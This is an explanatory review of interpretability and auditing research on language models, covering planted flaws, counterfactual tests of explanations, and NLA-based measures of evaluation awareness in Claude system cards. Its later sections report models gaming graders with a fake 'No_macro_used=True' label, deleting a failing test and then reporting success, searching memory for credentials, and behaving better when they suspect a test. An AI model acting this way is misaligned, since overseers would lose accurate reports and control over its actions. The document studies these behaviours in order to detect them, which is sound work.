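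Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data greatly reduced the trace. When half of the data was unrelated, the agent's average score never exceeded 2. But the extra text could also weaken the planted behaviour, and Llama in particular learned the false facts less well.

This objection applies to some games more than others. The Marks model learned about reward models in the middle of ordinary text and then acted on 47 biases, so its training was less narrow than that of a model trained only on cake baking. The NLA also read that model's own activations, not differences from an earlier version. When AuditBench planted a behaviour by demonstration, half of the conversations it used were ordinary. But the AuditBench models that were easiest to audit had learned from documents, as had the models given false facts in Minder and colleagues' study.

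### The same flaw planted in different ways

*The Model Organism Lottery* tested how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. It covers 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers adjusted the training so that almost all models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool found that quirk therefore could not come mainly from how often the models displayed it.

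Large differences remained between the methods. The most realistic one altered some of the data from one stage of the original model's training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. The resulting quirks were among the hardest to reveal with activation oracles and steering. The ranking of the other methods depended on the quirk, the tool and the base model, but reordering the training data made little difference.

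The researchers also trained 96 student models on the responses of models that already had a quirk. An AI investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the students. This may be because fine-tuning data written to instill a quirk has an unnatural style, which leaves an extra trace in the model. A student learns from the original model's ordinary writing, so it may acquire the quirk without that trace.

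These results also weaken the case for mixing in unrelated data as a remedy. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about as easy in four. The models had about a billion weights, and larger ones might respond differently. But benchmark designers can't assume that a test is realistic because the training data was mixed.

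Planting a flaw can also make it artificially hard to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe two models that each gave false baking advice in 71% of tests. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. They also examined 19 models from the *Lottery* collection with the logit lens, a tool that converts an activation from the middle of a model into scores for possible next words. The lens revealed more about the planted flaw in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

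Chatting with a damaged model can also be uninformative. Models in another collection had learned a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car, from examples whose answers were only "yes" or "no". When asked to explain a decision, one model gave no reasons. An auditor's failure with such a model is weak evidence of how the auditor would do with a fluent one.

Wang and colleagues suggest training on pairs of better and worse responses, then averaging the weights of the fine-tuned and original models:

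$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{tuned}}$$

With $q=1$, the model keeps the full fine-tuning, and with $q=0$, it returns to the original. A value in between can preserve much of the planted behaviour while repairing some of the damage, but it won't necessarily make the flaw resemble one that arose by accident.

### Why researchers still use planted flaws

The usual reply to these objections is that planted flaws are among the few cases where the right answer is known. If an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, the model may be sound or the audit may have failed. When researchers have planted a flaw, they can count how often audits miss it. Karvonen and colleagues' CHIVE pipeline gets known answers for natural behaviour by editing prompts, but those answers are about what a model does, not whether it has a hidden goal.

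The same approach can measure false alarms if some of the targets have no planted flaw. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included such models in a test of Anthropic's auditing procedure. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Two harmless models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, since a procedure that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still pass both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs had not learned to conceal what they were doing, so the test shows little about models that hide their aims.

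Because nobody knows which training method best imitates the flaws of future models, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of target. *The Model Organism Lottery* agrees and adds that researchers should match how often the targets show the behaviour. Average success rates can hide the most important differences between targets. Across all its tools, AuditBench's agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. An evaluator worried about a model that conceals its goals well should give more weight to the result on the hardest type, although even models of that type may be easier to audit than one whose flaw nobody planted.

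## Tests on naturally occurring behaviour

Researchers don't know the cause of a naturally occurring flaw, so they can't check an explanation of it against a known answer. They can instead use the explanation to predict how the model will respond to a changed input, then run the model on that input to test the prediction. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps a reader make such predictions correctly.

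Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this idea to explanations in ordinary language. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Precision is the share of such expectations that the model's actual answers match. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50%. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. For example, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because few people there eat pork, then denied that pork belly is hard to find there.

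Readers can often predict a model's answer without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore compares two predictions:

$$\hat{y}_1 = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}_2 = P(x, y, e, x')$$

Here $P$ is the predictor, $x$ is the original input, $y$ is the model's answer to it, $x'$ is the changed input and $e$ is the explanation. The explanation is useful only if $\hat{y}_2$ is right more often than $\hat{y}_1$.

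### How CHIVE finds causes

Researchers had mostly run such tests in narrow settings, such as exam questions with a planted hint. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find more varied cases in ordinary use. It works in four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. To test tools, the researchers used 4,714 prompts, about nine-tenths of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
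2. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, screens the responses for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It then writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
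4. A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers kept investigations that averaged at least 8 over five judgements.

In the `randomNum` case, renaming `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` reduced Gemma-3-27B's errors from 26 of 30 responses to 1. Renaming only `max` reduced the error rate to about 17%, and renaming only `min` reduced it to about 7%, so the error depended mainly on the two names appearing together. Removing the surrounding code left the rate at about 93%, which ruled out the rest of the script as the cause. Adding a comment that explained the two parameters lowered the rate only to about 73%.

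The agent's explanation may still be incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues graded tools only against the measured results. From each investigation, they drew up to four claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if by at most 15, and discarded claims where the change fell between those thresholds.

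This gap makes it unlikely that chance determines the labels. If an edit had no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, fewer than one in 1,000 comparisons between two sets of 30 responses would show a difference of 50 points or more. But the threshold also excludes some real causes. An edit that completely removes a behaviour with a rate of 40% lowers it by only 40 points, so a claim that the edit reduces the behaviour can't be labelled true.

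The researchers also removed claims with vague causes, edits whose effects they could not reproduce and edits that changed several things at once. After this filtering and some balancing of true and false claims, 1,294 of the 4,433 claims about Gemma remained. An investigation cost $1 to $2 in fees for the Claude models, not counting the cost of running the target.

### Comparing tools with the transcript alone

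In the main test, the predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. The researchers then repeated the test with one tool added, which the predictor could use up to five times per claim. With the activation oracle, it could ask a question about any part of the transcript. With the NLA, it received explanations of up to 32 tokens per call. With the SAE, it received the labels of the 15 most active features on each of up to 32 tokens.

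| Available to the predictor | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The table gives AUROC on the 1,294 claims about Gemma. No tool helped any of the three predictors, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA and the SAE.

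The researchers looked for an uplift in several ways but found none. They varied the number of calls and tokens, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. On short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's explanation of every token. They also repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and on all 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma.

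The result applies to the particular versions of the tools they used, which anyone can download. Most claims in explanations from the released Gemma-3-27B NLA had failed Lek and colleagues' check. A more accurate NLA might do better, but most outside evaluators would have to train one.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. The predictor usually switched to predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Its overall accuracy fell by about 2 points, to roughly 72%.

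Karvonen and colleagues examined the NLA's explanations to find out why. The explanations usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. An LLM judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Giving the judge the explanations of every token, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised the share to only 1.2%, so a poor choice of tokens was not the main problem.

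Weaker clues were more common. A second judge found at least one explanation supporting the link for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Ranking the claims by these clues alone gave an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the predictor given only the transcript. Combining the clues with that predictor's output changed its AUROC by only 0.001, so they added almost no information.

When the explanations don't state a link, the predictor has to interpret the omission. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The NLA's explanations never mentioned this limitation. The predictor correctly inferred from this omission that reminding Gemma that a chatbot must reply in natural language would make no difference.

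The same kind of inference failed when Gemma had to write an introduction to a story headlined "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Gemma invented secret acts of charity by the actor. The NLA's explanation of "Crew" did not mention charity, so the predictor inferred that replacing the word with "Fans" would not affect the charity story, but the replacement removed it. As in Chalnev's arithmetic test, an omission from the explanation was weak evidence about how the model would behave.

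Some explanations misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its prompt. The NLA's explanations described Gemma as listing famous streamers, which was plausible because xqc is one. Given these explanations, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, although it had leaned towards the right answer when it had only the transcript.

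The tools sometimes helped, but the gains did not outweigh the losses. In the `randomNum` case, according to Karvonen and colleagues' summary of the work, an explanation described Gemma as probably generating an integer between min and max, which helped the predictor recognise that the names were misleading Gemma.

### What the test leaves open

The predictor could read activations but could not change them or run edited prompts. Otherwise it could have carried out the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result. This rule excludes steering, the method used in the rhyme experiment. The results therefore show that reading the tools' output did not improve predictions, but they do not show whether the output could help someone design a useful intervention.

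Every cause in the test was also something a researcher could change in the prompt, so it was visible in the transcript. Many planted flaws are easier for tools to find because an investigator can look for a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as the secret word in Taboo. In the Twitch case, the cause was one ordinary setting among many, and the predictor had to work out that it mattered.

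In a comment under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the summary, one of the paper's authors says the test was fair and the result is a reason to trust the tools less. But the author had expected the tools to be most useful where researchers can't easily test behaviour by editing prompts. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm because it suspects it is being tested, without saying so. Testing this would require a scenario that offers an opportunity for serious harm and looks real, which is very hard to build. The CHIVE result doesn't rule out that activations would help in such cases, but it gives no evidence that they would.

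Some causes in CHIVE were far from obvious, so the tools had a chance to help. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and gave the show's popularity as a reason in its written reasoning. When the researchers moved the show from the start of the list to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A tool that revealed that list position mattered would have corrected the stated reason.

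Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach. Some edits may have effects that no one can predict without running them, so an AUROC of 0.81 could be close to the limit or far below it. The unfiltered claims provide some evidence that predictors can improve. On claims with vague causes, Qwen3-8B reached 0.848 after training on CHIVE's experiments, compared with 0.822 for Opus. On the filtered claims, trained models only matched Opus.

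The researchers suggest that the tools may have failed because a model's activations don't contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would need access to the weights or circuits. Or the activations may contain the information, but current tools don't extract it or the predictor doesn't use those tools well. One way to find out would be to train an oracle on CHIVE's experiments. If it still failed on new cases, it would be more likely that the activations lack the information.

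### Can tools suggest causes that nobody would guess?

Defenders of these tools often argue that they don't have to be reliable if they suggest hypotheses that researchers can check by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs partly for this purpose. Their case studies are among the few public examples of an interpretability tool suggesting the cause of a model's behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model could have guessed those causes without an NLA. They described each of four behaviours without mentioning its cause and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 for their five best hypotheses. Both models' training data ended before the NLA paper appeared, so they could not have memorised its findings. Each model made ten attempts, and a judge checked whether the hypotheses included the published cause.

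| Behaviour | Cause suggested with the NLA | Opus 4.1: first guess / in first three | Opus 4.5: first guess / in first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude answers an English prompt in Russian | Training examples with translated prompts but untranslated replies | 9 / 10 | 3 / 6 |
| Claude gives the right answer although its calculator returned a wrong one | Claude had already worked out the answer | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
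| Claude completes a rhyming couplet | Claude chose a rhyme before starting the line | 2 / 8 | 7 / 10 |
| Claude repeats a wrong answer after reasoning its way to the right one | Claude had memorised the problem with a wrong answer | 10 / 10 | 6 / 10 |

The numbers are successes out of ten attempts. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time for every behaviour and both models.

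This weakens the defence for cases where someone has already noticed a behaviour and wants to explain it. A language model can list a few plausible causes from a description alone, and the hard part is deciding which one is right. The tool comparison tested that skill and found no improvement.

However, the researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so their wording may have hinted at the answers. The four published cases are also a small sample, and possibly a biased one, because the NLA's developers selected behaviours whose causes they could support by other means. Those causes may be easier to guess than most. An NLA could also save work by narrowing five hypotheses to one, especially if checking each requires searching a large body of training data. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this in the four cases.

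The defence is stronger when there is no known behaviour to describe. An evaluator might scan thousands of transcripts for unusual explanations, or look for an unknown quirk in a fine-tuned model. Karvonen and colleagues accept both as real uses, but their test covers neither.

### Training models to predict their own behaviour

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own transcript and a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer "yes" or "no". They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B. The larger model had run its own investigations, so it could not have improved just by learning from a stronger investigator.

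Both models improved substantially and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 on new investigations. These included conversations generated with Petri, which were very different from the training prompts. The self-versus-cross test showed that this improvement is not evidence of privileged access.

The training also generalized to hints, which it had not covered. In one test, users described a moral dispute and gave their own opinion, and Qwen3-8B had to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, it always said yes. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of cases where it had not.

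Methods developed for hints may not work as well elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gained 35 percentage points in the hint setting but only 2 on more general benchmark questions. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* used CHIVE to generate some of the questions for its observer's reinforcement learning. The observer estimated how often a behaviour would occur after an edit, and received a higher reward the closer its estimate was to the measured rate.

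Predicting the effect of one edit has little practical value, since an evaluator can run the edit. An explanation would be more useful because it could suggest a cause that the evaluator had not considered. The researchers also trained the models to write full explanations, including the experiments that would support them. They then tested how well five reader models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits with and without these explanations.

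Explanations from the untrained models did not change the readers' accuracy. Those from the trained models helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models had learned to describe specific experiments and results confidently, but often got the details wrong. Strong readers already predicted well from the transcript, so they had more correct predictions to lose, and they were capable enough to apply the false details to new edits.

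The hint tests show how an explanation can sound specific but be uninformative. When the researchers asked the trained Qwen3-8B to explain its verdict in a moral dispute, its explanation cited the user's opinion in 84% of cases where that opinion had affected the verdict and in 82% of cases where it had not. The larger model's explanations distinguished the two kinds of case better, with rates of 61% and 31%.

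*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a related weakness when models had to explain an answer by proposing a change to the input that would reverse it. Without further instructions, the models proposed changes that worked but were too large to be informative. Smaller changes often failed to reverse the answer. Telling the models to predict their own responses first did not significantly help.

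Models' explanations can be useful on simpler tasks. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that explanations raised the accuracy of predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and that explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference in results, because that study covered classification decisions about structured tables, while theirs covered odd behaviour and mistakes in free text. CHIVE also keeps only behaviour that an investigator model found unexpected, so it leaves out ordinary decisions, which a model may be better at explaining.

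## Use in assessments before release

The CHIVE researchers could check every prediction by running an edited prompt. Developers who test a model before release often need to know whether it behaved well because it suspected a test, and they have no such check for that question. If the model wrote that it suspected a test, an assessor can find this in the transcript. If it suspected a test without writing so, assessors can't verify their answer, because nobody can observe what the model believed.

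In one test, Anthropic checks whether Claude, working in a simulated company, will blackmail an engineer called Kyle. Claude learns that Kyle plans to retire Claude and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but the NLA's explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that explanation is accurate, the transcript is weaker evidence of what Claude would do to a real engineer.

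### Fifty tokens from each transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned such explanations into a measurement:

1. Software picks 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in a transcript, leaving out its tool calls.
2. The NLA explains the activation at each token.
3. An LLM judge decides whether each explanation refers to a test.
4. The transcript counts as showing awareness if any one of the 50 explanations does.

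The judge had to separate explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe the kind of task. For problems from SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as referring to a test, but "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%.

The researchers applied the measure to seven tests of alignment, nine tests of capability and several samples of real use. Among 50 transcripts of Claude Code sessions inside Anthropic, the procedure flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as a rough noise level. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those Claude never voiced suspicion. Anthropic's summary of the work reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding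 and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, compared with under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

A rule that needs only one mention in 50 is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose the NLA and judge together produce a false mention of a test on 0.1% of tokens. If these errors are independent, the share of clean transcripts that the rule flags is

$$1-0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$$

or about 4.9%, almost enough to reach the 5% line. With 500 tokens per transcript, it would be 39%. Errors probably cluster in practice, because tokens from the same transcript share much of their content, and clustering would lower the share of transcripts with at least one.

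The judge's 97% agreement with people therefore doesn't rule out frequent false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of explanations from clean transcripts, the rule would flag 78% of those transcripts. The low rates in real use show that it makes far fewer false alarms on ordinary material. But a count of 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, and exam questions may prompt more false mentions than conversations about cooking. A result of 26% on one evaluation is much harder to attribute to noise than a result of 6%, which means little by itself.

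The rule also distorts real signals. A sample of 50 random tokens often misses a brief suspicion but rarely a persistent one, so the final rate depends on how long the suspicion lasts as well as how many transcripts contain it.

### Three checks without an answer key

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe Claude's belief, so they changed conditions that should make it stronger or weaker and checked whether the measure changed in the same direction.

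One such check compared evaluations with real use. Many alignment tests involve harmful requests, so the researchers also included a harder control of real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. Rates on all the samples of real use were low, though not zero.

For the steering check, the researchers recorded Claude's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. They then added or subtracted the difference at every layer while Claude worked through six evaluations. Adding the difference raised Claude's measured awareness of being tested on all six, and subtracting it lowered that awareness, even on exam-style benchmarks where Claude never mentioned a test. They also re-analysed nine alignment tests from an earlier audit. Claude showed almost no awareness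 on six of them before steering. On the other three, stronger subtraction steadily reduced both the awareness Claude stated and the awareness measured with the NLA.

In the last check, Claude rewrote the user's messages in eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, it turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was equal or lower on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

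Random false claims would not have followed this pattern, so the measure does respond to something about testing. However, all three results also fit a weaker reading, that the NLA detects how much the text resembles a test. Any informed reader can recognise a benchmark question, and rewriting it removes the resemblance. The verbaliser is a copy of Claude, so it could recognise the SWE-bench format from an activation that represented only a bug report. In the steering check, it may have just described the vector that the researchers added. Subtraction is better evidence, because it reduced mentions that were already there. Researchers could test the weaker reading by having a model rate how test-like each transcript looks from the text alone, without activations. If those ratings rose and fell just as much, the NLA would add little.

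The researchers interpret the checks as establishing only a direction, so a measured awareness of 20% does not mean that Claude believed it was in a test 20% of the time. They also call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary. They recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions. This works best when the transcripts are of similar length and researchers sample the same number of tokens from each, so that errors affect both sides about equally.

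It would be easier to ask Claude afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue against relying on this because Claude could combine clues that it had not put together while replying, and a deceptive model could lie. They speculate that a verbaliser has less room for new inferences because it receives one activation instead of the whole conversation.

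### The suspicion that the NLA missed

The blackmail test was the only evaluation on which Claude voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. Unusually, the NLA-measured rate was lower than the voiced rate. A response in this test runs to thousands of tokens and the voiced suspicion takes up a small part of it, so a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss it.

Sampling doesn't fully explain the result, however, because even the explanations for tokens right next to the stated suspicion did not mention a test. These tokens are the closest the study comes to knowing what an explanation should have said, since Claude had just written the thought down. An NLA can presumably also miss suspicions that the model never states.

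### Claude Mythos Preview

In its system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead measured awareness at a fixed position. It first removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, then applied the verbaliser to the token just before each of the model's replies, where the model often stores information about what it will write.

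In the remaining simulated audits, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no awareness of a test, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unspoken. In 465 real coding sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed awareness. Anthropic cautions that false alarms may be more common in real situations with higher stakes, which ordinary coding sessions don't represent.

The rate of unspoken awareness in these audits varies widely with the unit counted. Some appeared in 28.7% of conversation branches and in more than half of whole investigations, partly because some investigations ended with a debriefing that discussed evaluation openly. A summary could report 7.6%, 28.7% or "most" with equal accuracy.

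Anthropic compared the verbaliser with a linear probe for test awareness. The probe was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's. The system card presents four cases that both methods flagged, including one in which the model refused to buy enriched uranium on a fictional darknet market. In each case, the probe's value was in its top 5%. Even if the two methods were unrelated, about 1 in 20 of the turns flagged by the verbaliser would have a probe value that high, so four selected cases add only modest support for the verbaliser's results.

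### "No_macro_used=True"

Some of the system card's cases concern graders instead of tests. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros, and defined an unused variable, `No_macro_used=True`, at the top of its script. The model wrote nothing about grading, but the verbaliser's explanations at the variable's tokens included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics", and others described what a grader was likely to check.

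The transcript is suspicious even without the explanations, because a false label that does nothing in the program has few innocent uses. The explanations add a claim about motive, but Anthropic states that it did not test whether the reasoning about a grader influenced what the model wrote. The verbaliser is a copy of an earlier version of the model, so it could also have inferred the motive from the variable's name. One way to test the claim would be to subtract a vector for graders from the model's activations at that point and check whether the model still added the variable.

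In another case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its repair broke a sixth test, so it deleted that test's file, arguing in its reasoning that removing a file was different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Explanations for about 10% of tokens referred to a grader, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". SAE features suggested that the model represented its action as breaking a rule, but none indicated awareness of a grader.

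Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbaliser because it referred to grading so often, and suspected that its own SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. That is possible, but the verbaliser could also have picked up the idea of grading from the system prompt, according to which most of the model's reward would come from making the failing tests pass. The frequency of the references doesn't rule this out, since the prompt can influence every later activation.

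When Anthropic did intervene, the results were sometimes surprising. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to finish a task and searched a running program's memory for them. An SAE feature labelled as representing unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Weakening the feature made the model use ordinary methods instead. Strengthening it also made the search less likely, because the model more often refused to continue. If the feature drove risky behaviour, strengthening it should have made the search more likely.

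### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

To test whether suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour, Anthropic subtracted vectors related to test awareness from an early version of Mythos Preview during simulated audits. The model voiced suspicion less often, and its misaligned behaviour rose moderately. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Deception increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with the vectors subtracted, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any steering.

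Anthropic had earlier found a similar pattern in Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, gives two possible explanations. Opus may be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. Or considering whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real conversations and the tests would be a fair guide. The commentary also notes that steering reduced stated suspicion of testing more than unstated suspicion, so a model that mentions testing less may still be aware of it.

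Later figures for evaluation awareness are higher. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the newest models in this series in November. They are two versions of one underlying model with different safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how evaluation awareness was measured for the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' output connects the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

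These percentages can't be compared with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, because that figure came from single turns and a different procedure. They suggest a rise among the four recent models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two new versions also voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

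In a post, cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The scoring scale makes this omission easy to overlook. When a judge connects awareness to a choice, it is interpreting the tools' output, and the connection may be plausible without being causal. Repeating the audits with the awareness vectors subtracted, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, would give at least a rough estimate of the effect.

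### The weight that system cards give to the tools

In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 described activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as methods its researchers had "experimented with". The tool then called an activation oracle was an early form of the NLA verbaliser. Anthropic later renamed it because it did not use the supervised training of Karvonen and colleagues' oracles.

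The later Mythos Preview card made firmer claims. It warned that the verbaliser may invent details, but treated a concept that recurs over several tokens as "solid evidence" that the model represents it. It was more careful about motives. When the model worked around a blocked command, features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the explanations suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. In June, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 went further, reporting analyses that indicated the model was aware that some reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out.

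Anthropic's overall risk ratings have depended on broader evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", attributing the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are evidence about model behavior. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security lists interpretability research alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

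This supporting role fits the evidence. Karvonen and colleagues found that reading activations did not help predict natural behaviour, although they did not test cases of unspoken suspicion. A finding from an NLA can justify a closer look at a transcript, but it would be a poor reason to lower a risk rating.

SAEs are also useful during training, because they need little enough compute to run on many transcripts. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception and flagged transcripts on which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude grouped the results and filtered out uninteresting cases, such as those where the model was only reading about deception, and people reviewed the most worrying groups.

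One flagged transcript came from a faulty exercise that told the model to delete files but gave it no tool to delete them. The model emptied the files instead, while a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Rewarding this solution could have taught the model to ignore restrictions. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found this way, but never used feature activity as a direct training signal. Training a model against a tool that reads its activations could teach the model to hide what the tool detects instead of removing it.

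### When the tool reports nothing

An NLA explanation may not mention a test because the model doesn't suspect that it is being tested. The model may also suspect a test without the explanation showing it, either because the suspicion isn't present at the sampled tokens or in the layer the NLA reads, or because the verbaliser leaves it out, as it did in the blackmail test.

Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a model did or did not suspect a test. The tool flags 40% of transcripts in which the model suspected one and 4% of the others. If it flags this transcript, the probability of suspicion rises from 50% to about 91%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to

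$$\frac{0.5\times0.60}{0.5\times0.60+0.5\times0.96}\approx0.38$$

or 38%. Running the tool again on other tokens would help if the problem was sampling. It would not help if the NLA consistently failed to put this kind of suspicion into words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in activations can't be put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. An NLA might also be unable to describe it, since its verbaliser starts as a copy of the model. The researchers don't know how common such information is, and report that it has not yet been an obstacle in their audits. But auditors who relied on NLAs would be unlikely to notice what they had missed for this reason.

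A probe trained for one property doesn't need to express it in words, and Chalnev's probes recovered digits that his descriptions always left out. But a probe can also miss a model's suspicion of being tested, for example if its training prompts announced a test openly and the model's real suspicion takes a different form. If an NLA and a probe both found no suspicion, that would be more reassuring than either result alone, provided researchers had shown that each could detect suspicion in comparable transcripts.

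### What outsiders can repeat

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their training code and the instructions for their judge. An outside group could therefore run the 50-token procedure itself on the released NLA for Gemma-3-27B, using WildChat conversations to estimate the noise level. It should expect more noise than Anthropic found, because so many of that NLA's claims are false.

This would test the method but not the figures for Claude, which depend on Claude's activations, NLAs that Anthropic trained for its own models, and private transcripts of real use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR and Frontier Design as outside organisations that tested the model before release. Both also tested Mythos 5.2, as did the UK AI Security Institute. Testers who can only chat with a model can repeat its behavioural tests but can't check claims about suspicion the model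 doesn't voice.

Anthropic could allow a partial check without releasing any weights. It could give outside testers the NLA explanations for a random sample of transcripts from evaluations and real use, hide which source each transcript came from, and have the testers grade them independently. This would measure the judge's errors and the noise level. To check the explanations themselves, the testers would also need to steer the model or run their own probes on its activations.
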